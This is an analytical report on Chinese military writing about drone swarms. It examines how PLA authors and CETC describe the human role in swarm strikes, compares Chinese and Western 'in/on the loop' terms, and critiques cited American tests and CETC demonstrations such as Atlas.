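# Chinese military writing on drone swarm command and the human role in swarm warfare

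## What Chinese military writers mean by a swarm and by a human in the loop

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Central Military Commission, through which the Chinese Communist Party controls it. Since the mid-2010s, PLA officers, China's defense universities and the state arms companies have written extensively about drone swarms, meaning groups of drones that exchange information and coordinate their actions rather than each being flown by a separate pilot. Much of this writing deals with command, because one person cannot steer fifty aircraft at once. Anyone proposing a swarm therefore has to settle which decisions the aircraft make and which stay with an officer. The hardest decision to assign is what to attack.

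China has built military drones for decades but came late to swarms. In *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, a study from the US research organization CNA, Ditter (2025) traces the first Chinese work on unmanned aircraft to the early 1960s. PLA experts he cites concede that scattered research later left China behind the United States. He dates rapid work on swarms from 2021, when a new five-year plan called for "intelligentized weapons and equipment". He finds that the PLA is developing swarms with an invasion or blockade of Taiwan in mind.

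"Intelligentized" is a term from the PLA's theory of military history, which divides eras by their "form of war", meaning the main technical traits of the weapons in use. In this theory, mechanized war gave way to informatized war, which relies on networks and data, and intelligentized war, which artificial intelligence shapes, comes next. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) dates the doctrinal shift to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University. Iida (2022), writing for Japan's defense research institute, reports that the theorists expect officers and AI systems to make decisions jointly, unmanned systems to do the central fighting, and people to withdraw from the front line. This leaves open how much of the decision-making people would still do after withdrawing.

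The evidence comes from several kinds of text that deserve different amounts of trust. A doctrine textbook is a good guide to the ideas the PLA wants its officers to learn, but not to the equipment its units own. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, points out that *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, prints nothing without authorization. Its articles are therefore evidence of what the institution will publicly endorse, but not of what officers privately believe. In the military journals, individual specialists make proposals that their superiors may or may not adopt. Engineering papers tend to be more open about obstacles. Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, call swarm combat an important form of future intelligentized war, then discuss how weak onboard computing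 and poor communications hinder it. (A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area and destroys itself in striking a target.) Not every Chinese paper on swarms is military. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), for example, starts from the civilian "low-altitude economy". Company statements need the most caution, because the company picks which flights to show and which goals to announce. None of these texts alone proves that the PLA has fielded anything. Two Taiwanese officers, Chen and Xu, are somewhat more trusting; they judged that the views of PLA researchers and the actual state of development were closely linked and reinforced each other.

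### Three types of swarm

Chinese authors write of both drone "clusters" and "bee swarms". Chen and Xu treat these as two names for one concept, which the US military had introduced in the late 1990s. Zhang Yan and Wang Le (2021) offer a more useful division into three types, based on how the drones communicate, in their *PLA Daily* article *当无人机拥有群体智能,会有怎样的作战优势?* ("What combat advantages will drones have when they have swarm intelligence?").

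In a pseudo-swarm, people on the ground fly each drone separately. The drones arrive together and look like a swarm, but they share no information. Zhang and Wang give the example of several hundred simulated attacks on the Aegis ship-defense system, which they say the US Navy ran in 2016. When eight drones attacked at once, the defense struggled to distribute its fire, and an average of about 2.8 drones (35 percent) got through because of numbers alone.

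A centralized swarm has a "brain" in a ground command center, which sends instructions to each drone. The drones do not communicate with each other. Zhang and Wang put in this category a flight of about two hours in November 2020, in which American ground software coordinated Avenger drones. They say an enemy who breaks the link to the ground disables the whole swarm. They illustrate this weakness with a 2018 attack in which Syrian opposition forces sent 13 fixed-wing drones against a Russian air base. The Russians captured six and shot down seven, using electronic warfare together with gunfire or missiles. The example is slightly odd because Zhang and Wang offer no evidence that one center controlled all 13.

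The distributed swarm has no central controller, and its drones coordinate by passing information among themselves. Zhang and Wang regard this type of swarm as the main direction of development. They cite an American test, which they date to 2017, in which three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones that changed formation in flight.

All four examples are foreign, and they support the ranking less well than the authors suggest. The distributed swarm, which the authors rate highest, launched and flew in formation but attacked nothing. The only drones in the article that got through a defense belonged to the pseudo-swarm, which the authors rate lowest, and that was in a simulation. So the case for distributed swarms rests on what the authors expect about jamming and complex missions. China's own demonstrations had not settled the matter at the time either. On state television in 2021, Wang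 Mingliang, a professor at the PLA's Air Force Command College, discussed a launcher for up to 200 drones. Ditter reports that he called the test a very important step toward a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one.

The typology also doesn't cover who decides on an attack. The "brain" of a centralized swarm may be software, as it largely was in the Avenger flight, where a program worked out the best plan. A distributed swarm could coordinate entirely on its own and still need an officer's permission to strike. Chinese writers use a different scale to describe who makes that decision.

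### In, on and outside the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Western and Chinese writers both describe human control by a person's position relative to this loop. They use nearly the same three phrases but mean different things by them.

In Western usage, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon can attack only what an operator has chosen, and "on the loop" if the weapon chooses and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these to two categories in American policy, the semi-autonomous weapon and the operator-supervised autonomous weapon. That policy is the US Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that its operator can override but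 that needs no further input to select and engage a target (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The Department asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level depends on the circumstances. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days, so these definitions may change.

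A 2025 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, describes the Chinese scale of human involvement. A person "on the loop" must still act before the machine strikes, however much the machine does up to that point. This implies that a person "in the loop" does more than approve the strike and directs the machine as it works, and that the machine strikes without any human act only when the person is "outside the loop."

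Chinese writers also have a three-stage scheme for how unmanned warfare will develop, from human-operated machines, to work shared between people and machines, to autonomous machine operations. The scheme is a forecast of who will do the fighting, whereas the loop scale describes who has to consent to a particular strike. The two are easy to confuse because PLA authors often read the loop scale as a forecast too. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter, 2022) summarizes a *PLA Daily* article that treats "in the loop" as an intermediate stage and "on the loop" as the trend in commanding autonomous weapons. On the Chinese scale, this trend means that officers give up steering the weapons but still approve strikes. To a Western reader, it suggests a larger step, to weapons that fire unless somebody stops them.

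Not every Chinese text should be read that way, though. Lim, who studied thousands of *PLA Daily* articles, describes a progression through the same three positions in which commanders delegate limited autonomy and retain "the authority to intervene". The Western operator *on* the loop has the same right to intervene, which is weaker than a duty to approve. The phrase "human in the loop" is therefore not enough to establish the human's role, and a reader also needs to check what the author says happens when the human does nothing.

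The official line is firm but does not help much with this. On the last day of 2024, *PLA Daily* carried an article insisting that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", which The Star covered in *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim counted 45 *PLA Daily* articles in 2018 that gave the human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it, and 153 in 2025. Much of that rise follows the paper's growing coverage of AI, from 967 articles to 2,513. He searched for set phrases such as "human-in-the-loop", so his count measures how often the paper repeats the commitment, not which arrangement each author had in mind. A commander could hold "final authority" by approving every strike, or by approving only the launch. In another article that Kerrigan and colleagues summarize, a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy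 finds a lasting human role in developing the technology, planning the operation and carrying it out, the first two of which come before any drone has found a target.

### One strike at each level

The table uses the example of a single loitering munition searching for a mobile missile launcher. It lists four ways to arrange the strike and what happens in each if the operator gives no instruction.

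| Arrangement | If the operator is silent | Chinese scale | Western usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator directs the drone, picks the launcher and orders the dive | No strike | In the loop | In the loop |
| The drone finds the launcher and asks for permission | No strike | On the loop | In the loop |
| The drone finds the launcher and attacks unless the operator cancels | Strike | No clear place | On the loop |
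| The drone finds the launcher and attacks with nobody supervising | Strike | Outside the loop | Out of the loop |

The mismatch is in the two middle rows. The third row does not fit neatly on the Chinese scale. It lies beyond "on" because nobody has to act before the strike, but somebody is still watching.

The difference between a drone asking permission to attack and announcing that it will attack can matter more when one operator oversees many drones. Suppose that 30 drones find 30 vehicles, and the operator has two minutes and needs ten seconds to judge each vehicle. She judges 12 and rejects three. If every drone must wait for her approval, the drones attack nine vehicles. If every drone attacks unless she objects, the same decisions lead to attacks on 27 vehicles, including 18 she hasn't looked at.

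The labels are easily confused. The American company Anduril, for example, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". According to Just Security, which cites a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must in practice decide whether to engage each potential target, which puts the operator "in the loop" in Western terms. A Chinese author could correctly describe the same practice as "on the loop".

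### Autonomy in flight, in search and in target selection

A drone can be autonomous in one task and depend on a person for the next. Autonomy in flight means the drone steers itself, keeps formation and avoids collisions. Autonomy in search means it covers an area and recognizes what is there. Autonomy in target selection means it decides which object to attack. Most of the techniques that Zhang and Wang borrow from fish schools and wolf packs concern flight. In one of them, a lead drone tracks a target while the others form up behind it, but Zhang and Wang do not specify who chose the target.

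Weapons already in use divide these jobs differently, so calling a weapon an "autonomous drone" doesn't specify whether a person or the machine picked the target. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing contact with the operator, but the operator had picked the target and did most of the flying. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could correct their course without a radio signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritize targets, while people selected the final target groups on their screens. The Russian V2U can reportedly do all three jobs with no operator, according to Just Security.

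Even target selection is hard to define for swarms, because a person may choose a group of targets and let the machines choose among them. American policy lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. *Just Security* describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks that might have belonged to the formation, the officer has approved a target, but the drones are deciding which tanks to hit, and some of those may never have been part of the formation.

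## What Chinese analysts took from American swarm programs

One of China's first military drones, the Changhong-1, was a copy of an American one. In the 1960s the United States often flew Firebee reconnaissance drones over Chinese territory, and a Chinese fighter first shot one down on 15 November 1964. Engineers in Beijing later studied the wreckage of a high-altitude version and built the Changhong-1, which first flew in November 1972. Chen and Xu, who recount this history, conclude that the United States also deeply influenced China's later work on swarms.

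Chinese analysts had no swarm wreckage to study and relied heavily on what American agencies and news outlets published. *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 foreign projects, 13 of them American. Its sources for the American entries include news reports, a Navy press release and several web pages from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Such sources describe a program's purpose better than its results.

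In *无人机蜂群作战的几点思考* ("Some thoughts on drone swarm operations"), Luo, Wu and Wang (2019), from a PLA unit, argued that the PLA urgently needed to study swarm tactics. They wrote that large, expensive drones were struggling to penetrate and survive modern air defenses, and that the leading military powers were already testing swarms as a solution.

### Perdix, LOCUST and Gremlins

Three of the American programs dealt mainly with getting many drones into the air. One was Perdix, a drone of about 300 grams designed by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Zhang and Wang cite the release of 103 Perdix drones from fighters as an example of a distributed swarm. They date the test to 2017, when the Pentagon announced it, but it took place in October 2016. According to Defense Daily, the drones flew together in a straight line, a horseshoe and a circle. Zhang and Wang write that the test achieved the expected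 "combat effect", which overstates what a formation flight showed. The Pentagon never announced a combat unit equipped with Perdix. The US military did not carry out what officials called its first armed swarm attack on American soil until January 2026, when it used other drones at a Florida training site. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) shows one of those drones blowing up an inflatable tank.

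LOCUST, the US Navy's Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology, fired small Coyote drones from tubes in quick succession. One operator was to steer the group as a single unit. A Coyote cost about $15,000, so a swarm of 30 cost about $450,000, while one Harpoon anti-ship missile cost $1.2 million. The Navy launched about 30 together in 2016. Zhao and colleagues note the rapid release and the self-organizing network, and list surveillance, escort and saturation attack as the swarm's tasks. The Coyote later entered service as an interceptor that shoots down other drones.

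Chinese engineers have since moved away from such small aircraft. In *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, Zhang and Dong (2025) studied the costs of several cheap American drones and compared three ways of launching a swarm. They recommend folding-wing drones of more than 150 kilograms, fired one after another from a box, because a swarm for a major war needs long range. The folded propeller and wings must also work reliably after leaving the box, and Zhang and Dong treat the engine clutch and the wing-opening motor as unsolved problems.

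Gremlins was DARPA's attempt to launch drones from a large aircraft and recover them in flight, so that their expensive electronics could be reused. Zhang and Wang, writing in September 2021, cite the results of Gremlins and Perdix as grounds for expecting small, cheap swarms to search, communicate and attack together in the near future. DARPA had not yet recovered a Gremlin in flight when they wrote. It did so once, in October 2021, far short of its goal of recovering four within half an hour, and no operational fleet followed. Zhao and colleagues date the program from 2015 to 2018, although the DARPA notice they cite describes flights planned for 2019.

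Chinese analysts' clearest criticism of the air-launched design is that it depends on a vulnerable carrier aircraft. Small drones have little range, so a larger aircraft has to bring them close to the target. PLA writers whom Chen and Xu summarize call this aircraft the "hive" and propose destroying it before it reaches the release point. A missile that brings down a transport carrying 20 drones destroys them all, whereas after release the defender faces 20 separate targets. Chinese interest in the idea has continued despite this criticism. In a 2026 headline, China Military Online, the PLA's news site, described the drone mothership as an "aerial hive" for winning future battles.

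### The human role in CODE, OFFSET and mosaic warfare

DARPA's CODE program (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) developed software that lets drones keep working together when an enemy jams their radio links and satellite navigation. According to DARPA, the drones recommend joint actions to a mission supervisor, who approves or rejects them. DARPA finished its tests in 2019, using real and simulated aircraft together, and handed the software to the Navy. Zhao and colleagues, who cite DARPA's page on the program, describe CODE in one line as a swarm for reconnaissance, surveillance and strike under heavy jamming. They don't mention the supervisor, but in such a short entry the omission is weak evidence of what they thought about human control.

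Zhang and Wang misjudged the same software. Their example of a fragile, centrally controlled swarm is an exercise with Avenger drones. The manufacturer, General Atomics, said that this software flew the Avengers and that five of the six aircraft in the exercise were simulated. The flight therefore tested software intended to handle the loss of the ground link, which Zhang and Wang say would disable it.

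DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program aimed to let small infantry units direct as many as 250 drones and ground robots in cities. DARPA held the last field experiment in late 2021. Zhao and colleagues emphasize the cooperation between drones, ground robots and troops. They at least mention the soldiers, but they do not specify which decisions the soldiers make.

Mosaic warfare, which DARPA presented in 2017, is a broader concept. It would replace a few costly ships and aircraft, each doing many jobs, with many cheap units that do one or two jobs and can be recombined like tiles. A force with ten scouts, ten jammers and ten armed drones can form 1,000 different teams with one of each, too many for a staff to compare in a few minutes. In 2020 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, therefore proposed a split between "human command"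 and "machine control". The commander sets the task and chooses a plan, and software works out which available units could carry it out. Mosaic warfare remained a way of designing forces, so it had no final test to pass or fail.

Zhao and colleagues cite both the DARPA vision and the institute's study, but their scheme for evaluating swarms does not clearly separate command from control. The scheme scores target identification, target assignment and route planning under "decision", and it lists personnel alongside equipment as things a swarm needs. An evaluator could use it to measure how well a swarm assigns targets without recording whether an officer had approved the targets.

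Chen and Xu's summary of Chinese definitions shows a similar division. In a "loyal wingman" arrangement, a crewed aircraft leads several drones. People control the drones, sensors and weapons, and each drone serves as a forward "sensor" and "shooter". In a swarm, small drones share information and distribute tasks among themselves as the fight develops. Both definitions come from the same Chinese article, which specifies human control for the wingman but describes only what the drones do in the swarm.

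### The Aegis simulation

The American result that Chinese authors keep citing comes from a simulation, not a flight. Zhang and Wang's figure for the attack on an Aegis ship, 2.8 hits from eight drones, also appears in a 2022 Chinese article cited by Ditter. It originated in *UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a master's project by eight students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The students calculated an average of 3.82 hits on the destroyer as it was then equipped. The 2.8 figure is for a ship with one of the upgrades they tested.

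| Defenses of the simulated destroyer | Average hits from eight drones |
|---|---|
| Existing equipment | 3.82 |
| With radar decoys launched from a drone helicopter | 2.81 |
| With two more rapid-fire guns | 2.50 |
| With two more guns and new jammers | 1.56 |
| With two more guns, new jammers and decoy launchers | 1.12 |

The mistake probably reached China through the American press. Journalists covering LOCUST had already given 2.8 as the normal result of "several hundred" simulations and warned that several guns might fire at the same drone while other drones slipped through. Zhang and Wang give a similar explanation, and their date of 2016 fits the press coverage better than it fits the 2012 study. Balbuena and colleagues instead emphasized that, when they varied the inputs, better guns reduced the hits more than better sensors did.

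The assumptions matter more than the misquoted average. The students imagined a destroyer close to a foreign port, with civilians nearby. Four remote-controlled drones and four that home in on radar attack together at 250 kilometers per hour. The ship can first detect them at 1,000 meters, with a 40 percent chance of detecting each drone, which leaves about 14 seconds until impact. Balbuena and colleagues excluded the ship's missiles and five-inch gun because they argued that the drones would already be too close and that firing would endanger civilians. They also assumed the existing jammers would not work against these drones. That left two Phalanx rapid-fire guns and six smaller guns. Each Phalanx firing cycle had a 20 to 30 percent chance of a kill, depending on range, and each surviving drone had a 90 percent chance of hitting the ship. An average of 3.82 hits therefore means that about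 4.2 of the eight drones got past the guns.

To keep the work unclassified, the students filled their Excel model with public data and their own assumptions, and called the values placeholders. They ran it 500 times, which averages out chance but does not correct errors in inputs such as detection range. The model is a poor measure of what an Aegis ship can do, because it relies on these placeholders and leaves out the long-range missiles at the center of the system. It does support the more modest claim that using more drones helps the attacker. When the attack grew from eight drones to ten, the average number of hits rose to 5.4, and the share of drones that hit the ship rose from 48 to 54 percent. Even with drastically better guns on the ship, an average of 1.3 of the ten drones got through, because the ship detected some too late or not at all.

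In December 2023 the destroyer USS Carney "successfully engaged" 14 drones launched from Houthi-controlled Yemen, according to a US Central Command statement cited by Osborn, who heads an American military analysis center. Osborn did not know which weapons the crew used, but listed interceptor missiles, guns and jamming among the possibilities. The engagement does not disprove the students' result, because a ship in the Red Sea that is free to fire missiles is in a much better position than their destroyer. But it does make their result a weak basis for predicting how a swarm would fare against a fleet at sea.

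### Claims of catching up, and newer American efforts

Ditter records PLA experts' admissions that China lagged, as well as later claims that it had caught up or taken the lead. The simplest evidence for the later claims is swarm size. In 2017 China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state company, flew 119 fixed-wing drones together, 16 more than in the Perdix test. Chen and Xu call this a major breakthrough, but the Chinese drones took off from catapults on the ground, while the American ones had to survive release from fighters. Zhao and colleagues' lists suggest that China's lead was limited in scope. Their Chinese entries include larger formations, target assignment and a trial of ground attack, but nothing they describe as a test under heavy jamming, the focus of CODE, or in a city, the focus of OFFSET.

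Chinese researchers continued to look for American models. In *Analysis of Missile Observation, Interaction and Collaboration for UAV Swarm Application*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024), from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, examined Golden Horde, a US Air Force project to let guided munitions cooperate in flight. They wanted ideas for Chinese missiles that could work within drone swarms. In 2025, Zhang and Dong were still comparing Chinese box launchers with foreign ones and describing gaps in key technologies.

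By 2026 Chinese analysts could study American drone efforts shaped by the war in Ukraine. Wang Dongyang (2026), also of the Academy of Military Sciences, discusses these efforts in a *PLA Daily* article, *乌军无人作战经验加速向多国扩散* ("Ukrainian experience of unmanned warfare spreads faster to many countries"), and presents the Americans as learning from Ukraine. In one exercise, a Ukrainian drone unit caused about 70 percent of an American armored brigade's early losses, a share that fell below 30 percent once the Americans changed their tactics. He adds that the United States has used cheap one-way attack drones against Iran and in August 2026 announced a new task force for attack drones. He does not mention Replicator, the Pentagon's 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, which reportedly delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline.

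Wang describes the swarm as Ukraine's next step, with a few operators directing many drones equipped with machine vision. He warns that the spread of such methods could intensify military competition and raise the risk of regional conflict. Other news suggested American hesitation. In the same month as the task force announcement, the Chinese portal China.com (2026) relayed an American report that a US Army drone unit in Europe had been ordered to stop training with drones and become an ordinary infantry battalion again.

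## The swarm flights of China Electronics Technology Group

In 2016 and 2017 CETC flew three formations of fixed-wing drones, each larger than the last. Since then it has worked on fitting a swarm into military trucks and getting it to hit a target. Nearly all the evidence comes from the company or Chinese state media. The reported number of drones is less informative than how they took off, what they did in the air and what the people on the ground were doing.

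### From 67 drones to 200

CETC presented the first of these flights at the Zhuhai air show in November 2016. Working with Tsinghua University and Posong Technology, it had flown 67 small drones in one formation, 17 more than the US Navy had flown in 2015. *Swarms at War*, a 2017 Jamestown Foundation article by the analyst Elsa Kania, describes autonomous control and a network without a center, which would make this a distributed swarm. Chinese media also showed a computer animation of the swarm hunting down an enemy missile launcher, diving on it and destroying it. Kania mentions no real attack, and she does not describe the launch or any payload.

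More is known about the flight of 119 drones in June 2017. Feng (2017), in *Drone swarms vs conventional arms*, describes aircraft little larger than model planes, launched one at a time with huge rubber bands. According to *People's Daily* (2017), the Communist Party's newspaper, the drones took off in quick succession, gathered in the air, split into groups for several targets and carried out an encirclement in formation. The newspaper mentions no search for a real target and no strike. It reports that engineers set up the catapults in the hot sun and risked being hit on the hands by them. Early in the project, drones had gone out of control and fallen into valleys and reservoirs, and the engineers went after the wrecks to recover the data.

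The paper also explained why CETC counted fixed-wing drones separately. Drone displays usually use quadcopters, which can stop and hover if something goes wrong. The military prefers fixed-wing drones because they fly faster and farther and carry more. But they must keep moving to stay in the air and have fewer ways to correct their position, so keeping 119 of them apart is a harder control problem. The flight was therefore an engineering achievement, although a narrow one. Kania noted that CETC seemed to be deliberately following American tests, using more drones each time.

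Accounts of the 200-drone flight differ on the date. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, reported it as news on 16 May, together with a CETC plan for artificial intelligence, which matches a CETC event on 14 May 2018. But Ma (2018), who covered the event for the *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, wrote that China and the United States had taken turns breaking the record between 2015 and 2017, with China last setting it at 200 drones. Zhao and colleagues also place the flight no later than 2017, and the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* dates it to November 2017. CETC most likely flew the drones that month and publicized the flight the following May. Yicai Global says that the drones launched simultaneously and mentions scouting and emergency communications as possible uses, but it does not report an attack.

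At the same event in May 2018, CETC announced a contest that would test much more than formation flying. Ma reports that the rules barred satellite positioning and any human intervention between takeoff and landing. In one round, a swarm had to race through four gates placed at random along the route. In another, it had to search an area and hit the real targets there, losing points if it hit a decoy. In a third, the drones had to dock in flight with a lead aircraft. The organizers said that winning techniques would get priority in Chinese air force projects. The rules show that by 2018 CETC knew what its record flights had not tested. Ma was writing before the contest and so could not report whether any team completed these tasks.

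Some Chinese specialists later made a similar criticism of the whole field. Ditter cites authors who wrote in a shipbuilding journal that Chinese swarm research before 2021 had focused mainly on "large-scale formations and control", while American research had moved on to combat missions.

### Trucks and helicopters

CETC's next test, in 2020, replaced the rubber bands with a launcher that an army could drive to a battlefield. In an October report on a company video, the South China Morning Post wrote that a CETC institute had carried out the test in September. The launcher was mounted on a modified Dongfeng Mengshi, a light tactical vehicle that the PLA uses, and could deploy 48 fixed-wing drones. Helicopters released others in flight. The newspaper called them suicide drones, meaning that the drones themselves were the weapons.

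A report from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which Ditter summarizes, called the 2020 test the first practical test of a fixed-wing swarm for ground surveillance and precision strikes. The report lists both among the capabilities demonstrated, along with quick launches from the vehicle, drops from a hovering helicopter and changes of formation. Ditter's summary does not give the number of targets, hits or misses, or mention what the operators decided. The test is the first in the series with a reported strike, but the available details do not show how well the strike worked.

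According to Ditter, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) reported in May 2021 that CETC had tested a new launcher for up to 200 drones, in the same broadcast in which Wang Mingliang spoke of a step toward a "true swarm". A single launcher of that size would hold more than four times the 48 drones of the 2020 vehicle, and the vehicle that CETC showed three years later also held only 48. CCTV may have counted several vehicles as one system, or confused the 200-drone flight of 2017 with the truck launcher of 2020. Without a picture of a 200-tube launcher, the 2021 report is weak evidence for a separate machine.

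CETC's later vehicle, the Swarm-2, debuted at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. It became the launch vehicle of a larger system called Atlas, which also has a command vehicle and a support vehicle.

### What the Atlas footage shows

On 25 March 2026 state television broadcast what it called the first full-process demonstration of Atlas, from reconnaissance to strike. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) is a 79-second version of the report for foreign broadcasters, with a shot list. It shows the vehicle launching drones, an operator at work, and screens displaying the test range and the swarm. The engineer Zhang Wei says, "Our drone swarm has autonomously identified the command vehicle," and then, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." He points to a drone's camera feed and says that the drone has locked onto the target and is getting closer. A screen shows the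 "designated target", and a drone hits it.

The target was one of three that looked alike. According to the Chinese text from CCTV's military channel, Atlas completed its reconnaissance, picked out the command vehicle, opened the launcher and launched the drones, which locked on in the air and hit. The English version gives the same order. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) instead reports that the drones identified the vehicle after launch. The order matters for human control. If Atlas identified the vehicle first, an officer had a chance to check the choice before any armed drone left the truck. CCTV does not report whether anyone did.

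Zhang's wording does not settle it either. Somebody must have told the system to look for a command vehicle, because nothing in the appearance of three similar vehicles makes one of them worth attacking. After the system found a match, the operator may have approved the strike, or the software may have gone ahead without waiting for approval. An operator who approved it was "on the loop" in the Chinese sense, which Western writers would call "in the loop". If the software went ahead, the strike was "outside the loop", unless somebody was watching and could have cancelled it, which Western writers call "on the loop". "Autonomous strike" could also mean only that the drone steered itself into a target that a person had confirmed. The phrase "designated target" does not identify who designated it.

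The demonstration is also weak evidence that Atlas can recognize targets. A system that picked one of the three vehicles at random would be right a third of the time, and CCTV showed one success without reporting how many attempts came before it. Five correct choices in five trials would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of getting that result by chance is only 1 in 243.

The report's figures for swarm size are claims about what Atlas can do. A Swarm-2 vehicle carries 48 drones and launches one every three seconds to keep them safely apart, so launching all of them takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. CCTV says that a single operator can control up to 96 drones, the load of two vehicles, and its Chinese text compares this to holding nearly a hundred kites on one string. EurAsian Times gives the figure of 96 both for a single operator and for a command vehicle, which could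 have more than one person at its controls. Neither outlet reports how many drones flew in the demonstration, and the strike that CCTV describes involved one drone and one target.

CCTV says the payloads include cameras and strike munitions, and that a crew can choose the launch order, sending reconnaissance drones first to find the enemy, or jamming drones first to suppress the enemy before the attack drones arrive. The footage shows no jamming or return fire. Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military commentator quoted by EurAsian Times, went further, describing waves of drones overwhelming air defenses from several directions and drones flying hundreds or even thousands of kilometers to strike deep in enemy territory. The flights at the test range gave no evidence that the drones can do either.

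### CETC's assessment of September 2026

CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute was more careful than the television commentary. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), a *Global Times* report, covers an article on the state of Chinese swarms that the institute published on 6 September 2026. Although CETC became known for flying hundreds of drones together, the institute warned that such flights easily impress people and that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective." It proposed judging a swarm by five capabilities instead, and described China's progress and remaining problems in each.

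| Capability | What CETC says China has achieved | What CETC says is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover by themselves from losses, broken links and interference | The same resilience in swarms that mix types and work across air, land and sea under heavy jamming |
| Situational awareness | Drones combine their sensors to screen targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Reliable detection of small targets in cluttered surroundings |
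| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and reassign tasks | New tactics, and adaptation to an enemy who is adapting too |
| Mission execution | A full sequence from quick launch through reconnaissance and strike to damage assessment | Coordination with ground and sea systems and with other military services |
| Learning and evolution | Swarms improve through trial-and-error training and simulated opponents | Swarms that keep learning by themselves during operations |

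Most of the weaknesses in the right-hand column involve an enemy who jams, hides or reacts, or a battle in which the swarm must work with different kinds of equipment. A swarm of identical drones on a friendly test range faces none of these problems, so CETC's claims are best supported for the conditions of its own demonstrations.

CETC calls recovery from electromagnetic interference a mature ability of identical-drone swarms, yet it lists resistance to jamming among the research problems that need priority. It expects mixed swarms to become practical gradually, once algorithms and long-range networks improve, but in March CCTV had presented Atlas as already having drones of several sizes that complement each other. Both accounts could be true if Atlas carries different models but does not yet coordinate them closely in one swarm. In that case, CCTV's term "layered" would describe the mix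 of drones on the truck more accurately than a tested way of fighting.

CETC also criticized its industry, saying that rapid growth had led to duplicated work and too much attention to hype. The institute wanted common standards and interfaces so that systems from different makers could work together, and it called for frequent demonstrations and realistic drills. CETC has an interest in these complaints because it sells swarms and would benefit from more money for testing them. But a seller has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own products, so the admissions are more credible than the claims of mastery, for which Liang's report gives no test results.

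### Testing and delivery to the PLA

Liang, Hou and colleagues at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University had described the testing problem six years earlier in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* (2020). They credited CETC with showing dense launches, grouping and encirclement, but wrote that Chinese research on testing how swarms fight together was "basically blank". China could measure single indicators, such as the performance of one component, but it had no standards for swarm tests and no agreed way to grade cooperation. Developers usually built a test environment around one scenario and one algorithm, so nobody could use it to compare swarms.

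One of their own proposals illustrates why a count of drones is a poor measure. They wanted to know how well a swarm's radio network survives when the enemy shoots down the most important drones. Each drone *i* gets a share of influence, *S*ᵢ, based on how many neighbors it is linked to and how much the network's efficiency drops if it disappears. The shares add up to 1. The score for the whole network is

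D = −Σ *S*ᵢ ln *S*ᵢ

which is high when influence is spread evenly and low when a few drones matter most. Four equally influential drones score 1.39. If one drone holds 70 percent of the influence and the other three hold 10 percent each, the score falls to 0.94, and losing that one drone hurts the swarm badly.

Liang, Hou and colleagues then simulated two networks of 100 drones each, placed at random positions. The networks scored 4.41 and 4.49 out of a possible 4.61. The higher-scoring network kept more of its drones connected, both when losses were random and when the attacker picked the most influential drones. The comparison covers only two simulated networks, and the score measures a swarm's connections, not whether it can find or hit targets. CETC has not published a score of this kind for any of its flights.

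In 2020, the year of the truck test, specialists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) wrote that China's swarm research was still at the theoretical stage, according to Ditter. By September 2026 CETC was describing a shift from isolated experiments to "systematic deployment and large-scale application". Neither the *Global Times* account of CETC's claims nor CCTV's reports on Atlas name a PLA unit that had received a swarm, and no delivery of Atlas to a combat unit appears to have been announced.

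Ditter quotes a forecast, from a financial report on a Chinese drone maker, that China's military drone market would grow from about 6 billion yuan in 2023 to more than 10 billion a year by the end of the 2021–2025 plan. The forecast covers drones of every kind, so it does not show how much China spends on swarms. It also assumes that China spends about the same share of its defense budget on drones as the United States does, so it is not a record of purchases.

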